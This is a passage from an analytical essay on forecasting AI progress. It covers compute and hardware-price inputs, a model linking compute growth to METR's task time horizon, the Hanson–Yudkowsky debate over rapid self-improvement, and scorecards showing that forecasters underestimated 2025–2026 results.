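An equally large windfall from outside AI would match 2.3 years of growth at today's fivefold rate. That is still a lot, but large AI budgets have made the field much less sensitive to such luck.

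Astral Codex Ten identifies only two clear breaks in the trends so far. Growth in training compute sped up around 2010, about when researchers began switching to graphics cards. The length of tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers taught models to work through a problem at length before answering, an AI-specific invention. Two breaks are too few to estimate how often surprises will come, so it makes sense to forecast a wider range of dates.

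### Putting numbers on a slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues offer the most direct way to convert a change in compute into a delay. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also use compute. Ideas get harder to find as methods improve, so a laboratory needs ever more experimental compute to keep up the same rate of progress. Once that balance settles, algorithms grow at a constant multiple of the growth in experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, everything reduces to:

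growth in time horizon = constant × growth in research compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

If the theory is right, each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same amount. The researchers checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size but share nearly the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The researchers estimate that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't regard two families as decisive.

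They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and week-long tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

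This forecast depends on an easily missed outside input, the amount of calculation a dollar buys. To convert dollars into operations, Whitfill and colleagues assume that this amount will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. The table below uses their formula to show what happens if it doesn't. It starts from fivefold growth in compute and a seven-month doubling time, and uses the earlier figure of 1.43 for cheaper calculation.

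| Growth in spending per year | Doubling time if chips keep improving | Doubling time if they stop |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5× | 7 months | 9 months |
| 1.5× | 15 months | 28 months |

Cheaper calculation supplies 22% of the growth in compute when spending grows quickly, but 47% when spending growth slows to 1.5-fold. In the slower case, losing it nearly doubles the wait. The outside share therefore matters most in the scenario the study examines, and a forecaster who expects AI budgets to level off should examine hardware prices much more closely than one who expects budgets to keep growing quickly.

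Two assumptions limit the study. The first is that growth is constant, which already looks doubtful. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The second is that compute alone limits research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If compute growth halves and hiring continues, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model would not hold if AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute, a possibility Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out.

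### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, long before anyone could test that possibility, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, began a long public debate about how AI would advance. Hanson argued that each AI project depends on tools, ideas and products from across the economy, so gains spread and no project gets far ahead alone. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to improve itself would make a rapid local leap, which he called "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, quotes him describing a change over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

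The history of outside inputs mostly supports Hanson. Game players, web writers and volunteer programmers supplied things that no AI project could have made for itself at the time. A reader commenting under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that compute turned out far more important than Yudkowsky expected, and that algorithms account for at most about half of the progress, even in the estimates most favourable to him. Some newer estimates attribute more than half to algorithms, but compute still has a large share in all of them.

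Experiments on algorithms support the same conclusion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that a set of improvements together made training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times. Algorithmic improvements overlap, and the most important ones helped only with a lot of compute, so an isolated team with good ideas but few chips would have gained little from them.

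The small outside share since 2020 does not necessarily support Yudkowsky, because an input made specifically for AI can still come from outside the laboratory that uses it. Laboratories buy their chips from Nvidia, which depends on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. AI companies now pay the wider economy to provide much of what AI once got from it as a by-product.

The best evidence for Yudkowsky is very recent. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model, less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speedup by November 2026 below 4%. They now think AI that could replace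 a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

A speed-up of 1.7 times is still far short of a leap in weeks. Research compute may also explain much of the speed-up, as Tadepalli argues about Anthropic's acceleration. Yudkowsky's central claim is about AI that can do the research alone, which nobody has built yet. So Hanson better explained how AI reached this point, but that is weak evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research. Hanson's view would be much less plausible if one company pulled far ahead without a matching increase in chips.

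Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's forecast because he expected a new kind of AI to make her calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such change has occurred, although Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

### Why forecasters expected too little

Recent forecasts have tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

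| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
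| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The forecasters' errors are probably too large to be explained by an overlooked outside input. Todd made his FrontierMath forecast in August 2025, and the score of 94% came 13 months later, more than three years earlier than he expected. Someone who counted only the growth from AI research and spending, and so missed a 13% outside share, would have expected the same progress to take 15 months. Missing the outside inputs would have led to a forecast of more than four years only if they supplied about three-quarters of the growth. This is a rough check, because test scores don't rise in a straight line with effective compute, but the gap is very large.

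Todd gives two simpler reasons for his early mistakes. He was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the old one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On a steady log curve, going from 2% to 4% is the same size step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had expected a score of 10% to rise to something closer to 12%.

Neither of two other scorecards found that compute had grown faster than forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared reality with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Lifland and Kokotajlo had helped write. Compute had grown mostly on pace, with some doubt about the largest training run, but overall progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later raised that estimate to 75%. Open Philanthropy reports that forecasters in an older tournament on Metaculus,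 a forecasting site, underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated progress on compute. If they had underestimated benchmark progress because they missed hardware progress, compute should have exceeded their forecasts.

Forecasters have predicted some AI results accurately and underestimated others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The same forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

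Mathematics is the one field where an outside input might explain part of the surprise. Mathematicians built Lean's library, Mathlib, for one another, and AI developers later used it with Lean to train models and check proofs. The researchers who guessed 2054 may not have considered how useful an automatic checker would be. Todd doesn't suggest this, and nobody has tested it. A survey could easily test it by asking forecasters which inputs they had in mind before asking for a date.
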